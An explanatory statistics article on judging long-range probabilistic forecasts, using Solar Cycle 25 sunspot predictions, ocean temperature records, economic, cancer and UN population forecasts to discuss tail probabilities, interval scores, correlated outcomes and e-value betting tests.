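| If 105 to 125 was | Standard deviations out (bell curve) | Tail probability, bell curve | Tail probability, fat-tailed curve |
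|---|---|---|---|
| a 50% range | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| a 68% range | 4.6 | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 170 |
| a 90% range | 7.6 | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 1,200 |

The "one in 50 trillion" figure is unreliable as a literal probability, because it depends on the far end of a curve that no one has ever checked there, and the fat-tailed curve changes it by a factor of more than ten billion. But the outcome was far out whichever assumptions are used. On a bell curve, a peak of 161 or more would have had even a 5% chance only if 105 to 125 was a 28% range, and a panel that expected to miss almost three times in four would surely have mentioned it.

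These figures cover only high outcomes. A judge who would have been just as surprised by a peak of 69, which is equally far below the forecast, should double them.

### Why a small tail probability is weaker evidence than it looks

Most outcomes are less extreme than this one, and it is easy to read too much into their tail probabilities. Suppose the peak had come in at the very top of a 90% range, where the tail probability is 5%. That is the chance of a peak at least that high if the forecast is right. It does not mean that the forecast had only a 5% chance of being right, or that the odds against it are about 20 to 1. To get those odds, the judge also needs to know how probable such a peak was if the forecast was wrong, and it may not have been very probable then either.

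Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, calculated an upper limit on how strongly a tail probability can count against a forecast. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) describes the reasoning. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, tail probabilities over many outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value near 0.05 turns up as often as one near 0.5. If the probabilities are wrong, small values turn up more often. Sellke and colleagues took a reasonable family of alternatives and picked the member that makes the observed value most probable, so no other member gives stronger evidence against the forecast.

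In symbols, write p for the tail probability. The correct forecast gives every value of p a density of 1. The alternatives have densities of the form ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ piles up more probability near zero. The density at the observed p is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p. Putting that value back in gives the bound:

greatest possible odds against the forecast = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

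Here e is about 2.718, and the formula applies when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37.

| Tail probability | Odds against the forecast, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.005 | 14 to 1 |

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) also gives the first and last values. A judge who first gave the forecast an even chance of being right would, after an outcome with a 5% tail probability, still have to give it at least a 29% chance, well above 5%.

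The bound can fail slightly when a test looks in only one direction, as the tail probabilities above do (*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, 2015). It is also only a ceiling, so the real odds may be much lower. Astronomers who study planets around other stars have got this backwards. *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025) traces the error to a 2013 paper, of which Benneke was an author, that used the formula in reverse to turn odds into a significance level. The 2013 paper reported odds of 21 to 1 as "at least" a three-sigma result, when the formula supports only "at most".

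A ceiling is therefore useful mainly when it is low. For the panel, the bell curve with a 68% range gives a ceiling of about 13,000 to 1, and the fat-tailed curve gives about 12 to 1. Under the first ceiling, the evidence against the forecast could be very strong, but it need not be.

Tail probabilities also can't show that a forecast was good. If the peak had been exactly 115, the tail probability would have been 50%, no matter how wide the panel's range was.

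### What one miss does to a forecaster's reputation

A judge usually knows something about how reliable forecasters are before the outcome arrives. Suppose that 30% of those who publish 90% ranges are overconfident, and that their ranges miss 50% of the time instead of 10%. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 300 are overconfident, and 150 of them will miss. The other 700 are sound, and 70 of them will miss. Overconfident forecasters therefore account for 150 of the 220 misses, or 68%. A single miss raises the chance that a forecaster is overconfident from 30% to 68%.

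A single hit changes less. It leaves 150 overconfident forecasters among 780, so the chance falls from 30% to 19%.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 10% of forecasters were overconfident, a miss would raise the chance that this one is overconfident to 36%, so the forecaster would probably still be sound. A few misses would outweigh the starting figure, but with one outcome a decade, they would take decades to observe.

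This calculation treats every miss alike, although a narrow miss is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a wide one. A forecaster who gives a 90% range of 105 to 125 might be sound, or might be overconfident, with errors that follow a bell curve so wide that the range holds only half of them. A peak of 126 is about 1.6 times as probable if the forecaster is overconfident, so it would raise the probability of overconfidence from 30% to only 41%. A peak of 161 would make overconfidence almost certain, though bell curves are often unreliable that far from the centre.

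A miss may mean that the panel was overconfident and made its range too narrow, or that the whole forecast was too low, perhaps because of a fault in the measurements behind it. A single outcome is not enough to tell which, but the record of past cycles gives some reason to think the range was too narrow.

### A benchmark from 24 past peaks

The simplest rival to the panel's forecast uses no solar physics and assumes the next peak will resemble the earlier ones. SIDC's *Cycles durations* gives the official heights of cycles 1 to 24, which run from 81.2 to 285.0, with a mean of 178.7 and a standard deviation of 57.8. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has a 90% range of 84 to 274, which contains 21 of the 24 past peaks (87.5%), so the curve fits reasonably well. Cycle 25 was quite ordinary by this standard, with a peak higher than ten of the earlier ones and lower than the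 other 14.

Another benchmark is a forecast that the next peak will equal the last one. Cycle 24 peaked at 116.4, so the panel's central estimate was almost the same as this benchmark. Past changes between peaks can guide how wide a range the benchmark needs. Over 23 steps from one cycle to the next, the median change was 48 and the largest was 153. Only one peak came within ten of the one before it. The rise from 116.4 to 161 was slightly smaller than the median change.

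Riley (2022), in *On the Strength and Duration of Solar Cycle 25*, argued that large swings do not occur from one cycle to the next, and that there is little evidence that a very small peak can precede a much larger one. This is hard to reconcile with the official table, in which cycle 7 peaked at 119.2 and cycle 8 at 244.9.

The panel had reason to think it could do better than the historical record. The magnetic field at the Sun's poles at solar minimum seems to seed the next cycle, and in 2019 it was about as weak as before cycle 24. "We had it pretty easy," Upton told Quanta Magazine for *How Scientists Are Tackling the Tricky Task of Solar Cycle Prediction* (2023). Many of the forecasts the panel trusted most also agreed with one another. Nandy (2020), in *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions*, found that four forecasts from physical models averaged 110.5, with a standard deviation of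 only 13.5, and took this as a sign of progress in understanding the Sun.

But all four relied on the same idea about polar fields, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Upton and Hathaway point out that direct measurements of those fields cover only three complete earlier cycles. Three cycles show little about how field strength relates to the next peak, so they gave little support for a margin of ten sunspots.

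### Two ways to compare rivals

The judge can compare any two forecasts using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one forecast gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. For a quantity such as a sunspot number, both probabilities have to cover the same narrow range of values. The benchmark from past cycles gave a peak between 160.5 and 161.5 a probability of about 0.66%. The panel's forecast gave it about one in a million, if the panel's margin was one standard deviation. The likelihood ratio is then about 6,500 to 1 in favour of the benchmark.

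This method needs a full curve, and it is very sensitive to the far tails. With a fat-tailed curve for the panel, the ratio drops from 6,500 to about 18. The *interval score* avoids the problem by using only the ends of the range:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here u and l are the upper and lower ends of the range, and α is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside it, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. Each unit of width adds one point, and for a 90% range, a miss adds another 20 points for each unit between the outcome and the nearer end.

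Because of the multiplier, forecasters do best by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one unit adds one point for certain and saves 20 points whenever the outcome is above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an outcome is more than one in 20, and lowering it is worthwhile if the chance is less. The forecaster does best by leaving exactly a 5% chance above the range and, by the same argument, 5% below it.

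If 105 to 125 was a 90% range, the panel's score is 20 + 20 × 36 = 740. The benchmark's range is 190 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 190. If the peak had been 120, the panel would have scored only 20, because its range was so narrow, and easily beaten the benchmark.

McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues made a rival forecast in *Overlapping Magnetic Activity Cycles and the Sunspot Number* (2020), expecting one of the strongest cycles on record. They studied "terminators", the moments when the magnetic activity of an old cycle dies out at the Sun's equator. Over 270 years of records, a shorter gap between terminators had tended to precede a stronger cycle. From this pattern they forecast a peak sunspot number of 233, with a 68% range of 204 to 254 and a 95% range of 153 to 305.

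The other rival forecast is the average of all the forecasts. Riley, citing a published version of Nandy's review, gives it as 136.2, with a standard deviation of 41.6.

The table gives 90% ranges, which for most forecasts required fitting a bell curve. The curve for McIntosh and colleagues comes from their 95% range. The last column gives each forecast's likelihood ratio against the benchmark from past cycles, so a value below 1 means the forecast did worse than the benchmark.

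| Forecast | Central estimate | 90% range | Interval score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, if ±10 was a 90% range | 115 | 105–125 | 740 | less than a billionth |
| Panel, if ±10 was one standard deviation | 115 | 99–131 | 624 | 1/6,500 |
| Same as last cycle, with the usual spread of changes | 116 | 2–231 | 229 | 0.7 |
| McIntosh and colleagues | 233 | 165–293 | 212 | 0.3 |
| Past cycles | 179 | 84–274 | 190 | 1 |
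| Average of published forecasts | 136 | 68–205 | 137 | 1.2 |

The panel comes last on either reading of its range, scoring about 480 even if that was only a 50% range. Most of its poor score comes from the width of the range. A forecast with practically the same central estimate, but a range that reflected how much cycles usually change, would have scored 229 (third row).

This difference mattered to Capella Space, the satellite company in Shambaugh's study, which had used the panel's forecast to work out how much propellant its satellites needed. A more active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which slows satellites down. By April 2022 the air at 500 km was about two and a half times as dense as the panel's forecast implied, and Capella calculated that six of its seven satellites would fall out of orbit before the end of the year. Capella's own error was part of the problem, because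 the satellites proved 44% more sensitive to drag than its engineers had estimated. But Shambaugh notes that a forecast from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which had a similar central estimate to the panel's but a far wider range, would have served the company well if it had planned for the higher part of that range.

### When both rivals miss

In the table, McIntosh and colleagues scored much better than the panel, although their central estimate was 72 too high and the panel's was only 46 too low. They scored better because their 95% range was wide enough to just contain the outcome.

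The 68% range from McIntosh and colleagues was 50 wide and missed the outcome by 43. At that level the miss is multiplied by 2/0.32, or 6.25, so their score is about 319, worse than the panel's 245 if ±10 was one standard deviation. At the 95% level the order reverses, with McIntosh and colleagues scoring 152 and the panel about 1,100. The two ranges from McIntosh and colleagues don't fit a single bell curve, because the 95% range is three times as wide as the 68% range and should be only about twice as wide. A judge who chose the level after seeing the outcome could make either side win.

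The likelihood ratio is less sensitive to the choice of curve. It favours the forecast by McIntosh and colleagues over the panel's by about 2,200 to 1 with a curve drawn from their 95% range, and by about 400 to 1 with one drawn from their 68% range. But it shows only that their forecast was the less bad of the two. A forecast based only on past cycles gave the outcome three times the probability that theirs did.

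McIntosh has since claimed more. *Progress in the Revolution*, an article he co-wrote for radio amateurs, reports that his team's monthly forecasts for the first half of the cycle were wrong by 26.8 sunspots on average, against 45.3 for the panel's, and presents this as a sign of a scientific revolution under way. But its statistical tests compare the two forecasts with each other, and the panel's was not hard to beat this time. The tests also use 32 months of a single cycle, which are much less informative than 32 separate outcomes.

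The 2020 forecast was partly conditional. It assumed a terminator in the spring of 2020, and the paper said the predicted peak would fall by about ten for every three months of delay. The terminator came in December 2021, and the team lowered its forecast to about 185. That was much closer to the outcome, but the cycle was already two years old, and forecasts revised during a cycle should be judged separately.

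The average of published forecasts has the best score, but that is not good evidence that crowds forecast the Sun well. Nobody issued 136 ± 42 as a forecast, and Nandy sees no physical meaning in averaging such different methods. The outcome was also well inside both this range and the benchmark's, and the average scored better than the benchmark only because its range was narrower. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1.2, which is close to no evidence, so cycle 25 doesn't establish which is better.

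### A hundred forecasts of one peak

*Solar Cycle Prediction* (Karak, 2026) lists more than 130 forecasts for cycle 25, published between 2006 and 2024. With so many, some were bound to come close. Even if the forecasters had known nothing about the Sun and had drawn their numbers at random from a bell curve with a mean of 136 and a standard deviation of 42, about 8% would have landed within five of the true peak.

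Nandy's review includes a 2018 forecast by Li and colleagues, who predicted a peak of 168.5, give or take 16.3, in October 2024. They got the month right, and the height was well within their margin. But they expected the cycle to begin in October 2020, ten months after it began in December 2019. They also expected too quick a rise, and the two errors cancelled in the date of the peak. Their success is therefore poor evidence for their method, though this doesn't prove the method is worthless.

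Dani and Sulistiani also came close in 2019, when they applied four machine learning methods to the same problem. One method gave 159.4, which was almost exactly right, but the other three gave 110.2, 95.5 and 93.7. Anyone who remembers only the first result will think too highly of that method. Karak's table makes this mistake easier because it includes 159.4 twice and leaves out 95.5 and 93.7.

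Selection can make bad luck look like incompetence in the same way. If a hundred forecasters with correct probabilities each forecast a different, unrelated quantity, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see an outcome with a tail probability below 1%. A critic who singled out that forecaster would seem to have a strong case. The solar forecasts are different because they all concerned a single peak, and errors in forecasts of the same outcome tend to go in the same direction. Karak finds that almost all the forecasts from 2015 to 2021 were too low.

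The remedy is to choose the forecasts to compare before the outcome is known, or at least for reasons unrelated to it. The panel's forecast meets this condition because it was the official one from the start. So does the benchmark from past cycles, which anyone could have calculated in 2019. The forecast by McIntosh and colleagues is a less clear case. Riley complained in 2022 that it received disproportionate attention because extreme predictions are more newsworthy. If the cycle had been as weak as the panel expected, far fewer people would remember that McIntosh and colleagues had predicted a strong one.

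### Scoring only the extremes

People can also misjudge forecasters by looking only at extreme outcomes. After a financial crash or a devastating storm, the public asks who saw it coming. If critics judge forecasters only on such events, forecasters can improve their standing by always predicting extremes, and honest ones will look bad. Lerch and colleagues (2015) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

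The sunspot record illustrates this with two hypothetical forecasters, an alarmist who predicts before every cycle that it will peak at 250 and a plodder who always predicts 179. The plodder's figure is the long-run average, which a real forecaster would not have known in advance, but this hardly affects the point. Six of the 24 cycles peaked above 230.

| | Average error, six strongest cycles | Average error, all 24 cycles |
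|---|---|---|
| Alarmist, always 250 | 17 | 75 |
| Plodder, always 179 | 70 | 49 |

The alarmist knows nothing about any particular cycle and does much worse over the whole record because of the false alarms, but appears four times as accurate when only the strong cycles are counted.

The six cycles were chosen by their outcomes, and scoring them with a better rule, such as the interval score, doesn't fix that. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to the extreme part of the forecast but still cover every case, so that false alarms count too. A judge can also choose cases by what the forecasters said, for example by checking every prediction of a peak above 230.

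The problem is hard to escape when outcomes come about once a decade, because people tend to examine a forecast closely only after a surprise. If cycle 25 had peaked at 130, just outside the panel's range, few people would have written about it.

### The ocean record of 2023–24

Exceptionally warm ocean surfaces in 2023 raised the same questions on a larger scale. From April 2023 to March 2024, the average global sea surface temperature was 0.25°C above the previous record, set in 2015–16. Terhaar, Burger and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected*.

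To find out how unlikely the jump was, they generated many artificial temperature records with the same long-term warming and the same kind of natural variation as the observations. A jump of at least 0.25°C above the previous record occurred about once in 512 years, with a 95% range of once in 205 to once in 1,185 years. Without the warming trend, it would have been practically impossible. They then searched 270 climate model simulations and found occasional jumps of this size, so in their view the event gives no reason to distrust the models.

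Other researchers think the underlying warming has changed. In *Quantifying the acceleration of multidecadal global sea surface warming driven by Earth's energy imbalance*, Merchant, Allan and Embury (2025) estimate that the ocean surface was warming by 0.06°C per decade in the late 1980s and by 0.27°C per decade in 2019 to 2023. They found that 44% of the difference in ocean temperature between the El Niños of 2015–16 and 2023–24, which are natural warmings of the tropical Pacific, is unexplained without this acceleration. In *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo*, Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024) found that known causes fell about 0.2°C short of explaining the global temperature in 2023. They attribute most of the gap to a decline in low cloud, which left the Earth reflecting less sunlight.

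By the Sellke bound, a chance of one in 512 amounts to odds of at most about 30 to 1 against the idea that nothing had changed except the weather. The actual odds depend on how probable the jump was under faster warming. If faster warming made it a one-in-50-year event, for example, the likelihood ratio would be about 10. Selection also weakens the evidence, because scientists studied this jump because it was extreme. If they watch 50 unrelated climate records for ten years, there is a 62% chance that at least one will produce a one-in-512-year event.

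Terhaar and colleagues expect ocean temperatures to return to the earlier long-term trend after the jump. Those who think the warming has accelerated expect temperatures to stay above that trend.

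## How many outcomes a verdict needs

When an outcome falls outside a forecaster's range, more outcomes can show whether the cause was overconfidence or bad luck. The more overconfident the forecaster is, the fewer outcomes this takes. With one outcome a decade, a judge who only counts hits and misses would need 80 years to identify a badly overconfident forecaster and nearly 800 years to identify a mildly overconfident one.

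### Counting misses

Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges are sound, so that each has a 10% chance of missing, and misses are independent from decade to decade. The chance of five hits in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one miss in five decades. A judge who dismissed forecasters at their first miss would therefore dismiss about two in five of the good ones within fifty years.

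The binomial distribution gives the chance of any number of misses:

P(k misses in n outcomes) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of a miss, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k misses among n outcomes. Over five decades, a sound forecaster has a 59% chance of no misses, 33% of one, 7% of two and just under 1% of three or more.

A judge needs a rule, such as "reject at three misses". Any rule risks rejecting a sound forecaster, which is a false alarm, or accepting an unsound one. The chance of rejecting an unsound forecaster is the rule's *power*. By convention, statisticians often ask for at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least 80% power.

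Suppose an unsound forecaster's 90% ranges hold only half of all outcomes. After five decades, rejecting forecasters with two or more misses would catch 81% of the unsound ones but also reject 8% of the sound ones. Requiring three or more misses would reject under 1% of the sound forecasters but catch only half of the unsound ones. Six or seven decades aren't enough either. Eight are enough, because requiring three or more misses then catches 86% of the unsound forecasters and rejects 3.8% of the sound ones.

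| True coverage of the "90%" ranges | Outcomes needed | Reject at | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 or more misses | 3.8% | 86% |
| 60% | 13 | 4 or more | 3.4% | 83% |
| 70% | 25 | 6 or more | 3.3% | 81% |
| 80% | 78 | 13 or more | 4.5% | 81% |

The usual shortcut, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, gives 69 outcomes for the last row. The exact answer is higher, partly because misses come in whole numbers and no rule has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%.

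Ranges that are too wide also take a long time to detect. If a forecaster's 90% ranges never miss, it takes 29 outcomes, or 290 years, before a well-calibrated forecaster would have less than a 5% chance of matching that record.

These numbers apply when the judge ignores how far each outcome fell from the range. A single outcome far outside the range can be strong evidence against a forecast, as the peak of Solar Cycle 25 was against the official one.

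### Twenty forecasts worth two

Since nobody can wait eighty years, judges look to overlapping periods, other quantities, other places or other forecasters for extra outcomes. But these outcomes are usually correlated, so they are less informative than the same number of independent ones.

The *effective sample size* measures the loss. Suppose there are n outcomes, each with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always move together. The variance of their average is:

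(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent outcomes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. Adding more forecasts hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

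| Correlation | 20 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The judge needs eight independent outcomes to catch the forecaster with 50% coverage. At a correlation of 0.1, it would take 36 forecasts to get the equivalent of eight independent ones, and at 0.125 or above, no number would be enough. The judge could catch the forecaster with 80% coverage only if the correlation were below about 0.013.

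The correlation in the formula must be the one between the quantities being averaged. This is the correlation between forecast errors if the judge is checking whether forecasts run too high, or between hits and misses if the judge is counting those. The correlation between hits and misses is usually lower. When errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the hits and misses of sound 90% ranges have a correlation of only about 0.16, because two errors can agree in direction without both being large. Twenty forecasts then count as about five independent ones for checking coverage and about two for checking bias.

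### What the extra outcomes cost

Results from overlapping periods are the easiest to collect. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast every year will have 91 results after a century, instead of the ten that separate decades would give. But these periods overlap as heavily as the reruns of the Simon–Ehrlich bet did, so the 91 results provide only somewhat more evidence than the ten would.

Asking a forecaster about many quantities at once gives a verdict sooner. Eight unrelated quantities could supply the eight outcomes in a single decade. But the verdict then applies to how well the forecaster states uncertainty in general, and someone can be sound about rainfall and overconfident about the Sun. The quantities may also be less separate than they look, since a financial crisis can upset forecasts of growth, interest rates and government debt at once.

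Applying a method in many places tests it, but the same surprises often affect neighbouring places. In 2006, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao all had fewer than 1.2 births per woman. Using data up to that year, the three best models in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) predicted that fertility would rise in all four, but it fell in all of them over the next fifteen years. As evidence about the models, these four errors probably count as closer to one.

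Judges don't have to assume that places are independent if the forecast covers how they vary together. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, consider forecasts that consist of many simulated maps, for example of wind speed. The judge reduces each simulated map and the observed map to one number, such as the map's average, then ranks the observed number among the simulated ones. Over many dates, every rank should come up equally often. The average reveals bias, and the variance across the map reveals whether the forecasts get the contrast between places right. The method is sound however strongly the places are correlated, but each summary gives only one result per date, so a single decade's outcome still counts as one result, however many places the map covers.

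Pooling many forecasters of the same outcome usually adds the least evidence, because one surprise can make nearly all of them wrong, as Solar Cycle 25 did. Questions that resolve sooner also provide evidence, and a later section covers them.

### Coverage in practice: economies and cancer

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) is the largest check of long-range economic ranges, and it combines overlapping periods, many variables and many countries. Lunsford and West used about 150 years of data on ten variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, with 7 to 18 countries for each variable. For each successive year, they fitted six simple models using only earlier data and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then counted how often the actual average fell inside each model's 68% range.

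The study used 68% ranges because it had so few non-overlapping periods. For growth, each country supplied 93 ten-year forecasts, but at most ten of them did not overlap. There were at most four non-overlapping 25-year periods and two non-overlapping 50-year periods. Few outcomes fall outside a well-calibrated 90% or 95% range, so checking ranges that wide would probably have required longer records.

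The table shows median coverage for three of the models. "Steady" variables, such as growth and inflation, tend to return to a long-run average, while "drifting" ones, such as interest rates, can stay away from it for decades.

| Model | Variables | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average, treating years as independent | Steady | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Gradual return to the average | Steady | 70% | 66% | 54% |
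| No change from the latest value | Steady | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Past average, treating years as independent | Drifting | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Gradual return to the average | Drifting | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| No change from the latest value | Drifting | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Simple models can therefore give sound ranges ten years ahead, but no single model in the table does so for both kinds of variable. Lunsford and West consider the best ones reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none well calibrated at 50.

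Coverage varied between series, though much of this may be luck. For the gradual-return model at ten years, the middle half of the coverage rates for steady variables ran from 61% to 80%. If each series amounted to ten independent outcomes, a sound model would produce a spread of roughly 58% to 78%. The result at 50 years is less certain. With two independent outcomes, a sound 68% range has a 46% chance of containing both, a 44% chance of containing one and a 10% chance of containing neither. The low median comes from 92 series, but these are not independent because they largely cover the same two half-centuries, including the same world war.

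Coverage also didn't show which model was most useful. At ten years, the past-average model's ranges contained only half of the outcomes for steady variables, yet its interval scores were about as good as those of the gradual-return model because its narrower ranges made up for the extra misses.

In some fields, forecast ranges clearly fail even after a large allowance for correlation. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* describes 200 forecasts of the number of cancer cases in five Nordic countries, made from data up to 1987 and checked ten years later. The 95% ranges contained only 104 of the outcomes, or 52%. If the correlation between hits was 0.1, the 200 forecasts provided about as much evidence as ten independent ones. A well-calibrated forecaster would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of missing five or more times in ten.

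Coverage was 88% in Iceland, the smallest country, and 25% in Sweden, the largest. It was also much lower for common cancers than for rare ones. We would expect this if the ranges allowed for random variation in case counts, which matters less as counts grow, but allowed too little for changes in the underlying trend.

### The United Nations' population forecasts

The United Nations has published population projections with probabilities since 2015 (Alexander and Raftery, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*). The ranges come from thousands of simulated futures for fertility and life expectancy in each country. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes a test that used data from 1950 to 1990 to forecast the next twenty years in 159 countries, and reports that the ranges were reasonably well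 calibrated. But the model's designers already knew how fertility had changed since 1990, so this was an easier test than checking forecasts published in advance.

*Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) found that the 80% ranges from the fertility method then in use contained 74.0% of outcomes. The method treated past birth rates as known exactly, although many countries have only rough estimates. Allowing for errors in those estimates raised the share to 79.6%.

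Ranges can also be too wide. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) tested a method for countries that were not among the 159. The 80% ranges for total population in 2010–2015 contained the UN's estimates for every country except Swaziland, or 97% of them. The ranges look too wide, but the test covered only one five-year period, and a country's population changes slowly.

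In the longest and most recent of these checks, Ciganda and colleagues refitted the UN's fertility model to data ending in 1995, 2000 and 2006, and compared its forecasts for the following fifteen years with births in 144 countries and territories. Overall, the ranges contained close to the stated share of outcomes. But where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, the 80% ranges contained only about 63% of outcomes in years 11 to 15 of the forecast.

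In most of these errors, the outcome fell below the range. For the same group, this happened to 19.6% of outcomes over the full fifteen years, about twice the expected share. The model assumes that fertility recovers after falling to a low level, an assumption first based on 21 countries, 19 of them in Europe. Many of the recoveries have since reversed.

The 63% comes from 140 forecasts, and correlation between them makes it hard to say how strongly it counts against the model. If the forecasts were independent, the 17-point shortfall would be about five times the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the coverage rate). If their hits had a correlation of 0.1, the forecasts would give only about as much information as nine independent ones. The shortfall would then be 1.3 times the standard error, which could easily be chance. The three test periods overlap and together span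 only 26 years, so a fall in fertility shared by many countries would appear as dozens of misses. The model's doubtful assumption about recovery is at least as important to the case against it as the number of misses.

### A bet against the forecast

The binomial test is also awkward for slow forecasts because the judge has to fix the number of outcomes beforehand. In practice, people check after every outcome and object when the record looks bad. Suppose a judge recalculates the tail probability after each decade and rejects the forecaster whenever it is below 5%. A sound forecaster then has a 5.4% chance of being rejected within eight outcomes, 7.6% within 14 and 9.1% within 20. If the checking never stopped, the forecaster would certainly be rejected eventually.

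An *e-value* avoids this problem. It works like a bet against the forecast, at odds the forecaster should consider fair. Suppose a sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and thinks the forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome only 50% of the time. The sceptic bets half the stake on a miss and half on a hit. At the forecaster's odds, a winning bet on a miss returns 10 times the amount placed, and a winning bet on a hit returns 1.11 times.

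- After a miss, the stake is multiplied by 0.5/0.1 = 5.
- After a hit, the stake is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

If the forecaster is right, the sceptic has a 10% chance of multiplying the stake by 5 and a 90% chance of multiplying it by 0.56, so the sceptic should expect to break even (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1). The sceptic bets the whole stake again on the next outcome. The current stake is the e-value, and a large e-value means the sceptic has made a lot of money by betting against the forecaster's probabilities.

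To keep false alarms to 5%, the judge rejects the forecast if the stake ever reaches 20 (1/0.05). Two misses at the start would raise the stake to 25, so the forecast could fail after twenty years. If the sequence were hit, miss, miss, hit, miss, the stake would go from 1 to 0.56, 2.8, 13.9, 7.7 and 38.6, and the forecast would fail in the fifth decade.

The judge can check after every outcome because a bettor can't expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to stop. If the sceptic had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 against a sound forecaster, the sceptic could plan to stop there and expect to finish with more than the original stake of 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the judge checks and however long the record becomes.

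This freedom reduces power. Against a forecaster with 50% coverage, the bet reaches 20 within eight outcomes 73% of the time, whereas the binomial test has 86% power with eight outcomes. The bet needs 11 outcomes to reach 80% power.

The sceptic also has to choose a suitable rival coverage rate to bet on. If the ranges really hold 80% of the time, a sceptic who bets on 50% will tend to lose money, even though the forecaster is overconfident. A bet on 80% would multiply the stake by 2 after a miss and by 0.89 after a hit. The stake would tend to grow, but at the average rate it would take about 67 outcomes to reach 20. For the same reason, a small e-value doesn't prove that a forecast is sound. After nine hits and one miss, a sceptic who bet on 50% would have a stake of 0.025. That record is strong evidence against 50% coverage, but it hardly distinguishes 90% from 80%.

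Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, let the sceptic learn the rival from past outcomes. They use each outcome's position within the whole forecast distribution, not just whether it hit or missed the range. After each outcome, they refit a flexible curve to all the positions so far and use it for the next bet. This can detect forecasts that are too high, too low, too narrow or too wide, without anyone guessing the fault in advance. But the method places no bets on the first ten outcomes, so that the curve can stabilise. With one outcome a decade, that wait would last a century, so a judge of slow forecasts has to name the rival at the start.

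### When the bets overlap

Multiplying the stake is valid only if each bet is fair given the results already known. Bets on ten-year forecasts issued every year don't meet this condition. If the average for 2031 to 2040 falls outside its range, the average for 2032 to 2041 probably will too, because nine of the ten years are the same. Suppose each range is sound and misses 10% of the time overall, but a miss raises the chance that the next range misses to 60%. The sceptic's expected stake after two bets is then about 2, when it should be 1. The sceptic wins twice on much the same event, and two such misses would be enough to reject a sound forecaster.

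Arnold and colleagues solve this by sorting the forecasts into separate sequences. Forecasts issued in 2030, 2040 and 2050 would go into one, those issued in 2031, 2041 and 2051 into another, and so on, making ten sequences with no overlap inside any of them. The judge multiplies the bets within each sequence and averages the ten stakes. This average is a valid e-value at a date fixed in advance. To be free to check at any time, the judge has to average the highest stake that each sequence has reached so far and meet a higher threshold:

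20 × e × ln(10) ≈ 125

Here e is again 2.718, and 10 is the number of sequences. With the 50% rival, three misses in a row multiply a stake by exactly 125, so even if all ten sequences began with three misses, the average would be just below the higher threshold. A judge who uses only one forecast per decade can keep the threshold of 20, so using overlapping forecasts may delay a verdict.

The method has now had a large trial on forecasts that can be checked sooner. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied it to nine models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The American record alone supplied 470 months for testing.

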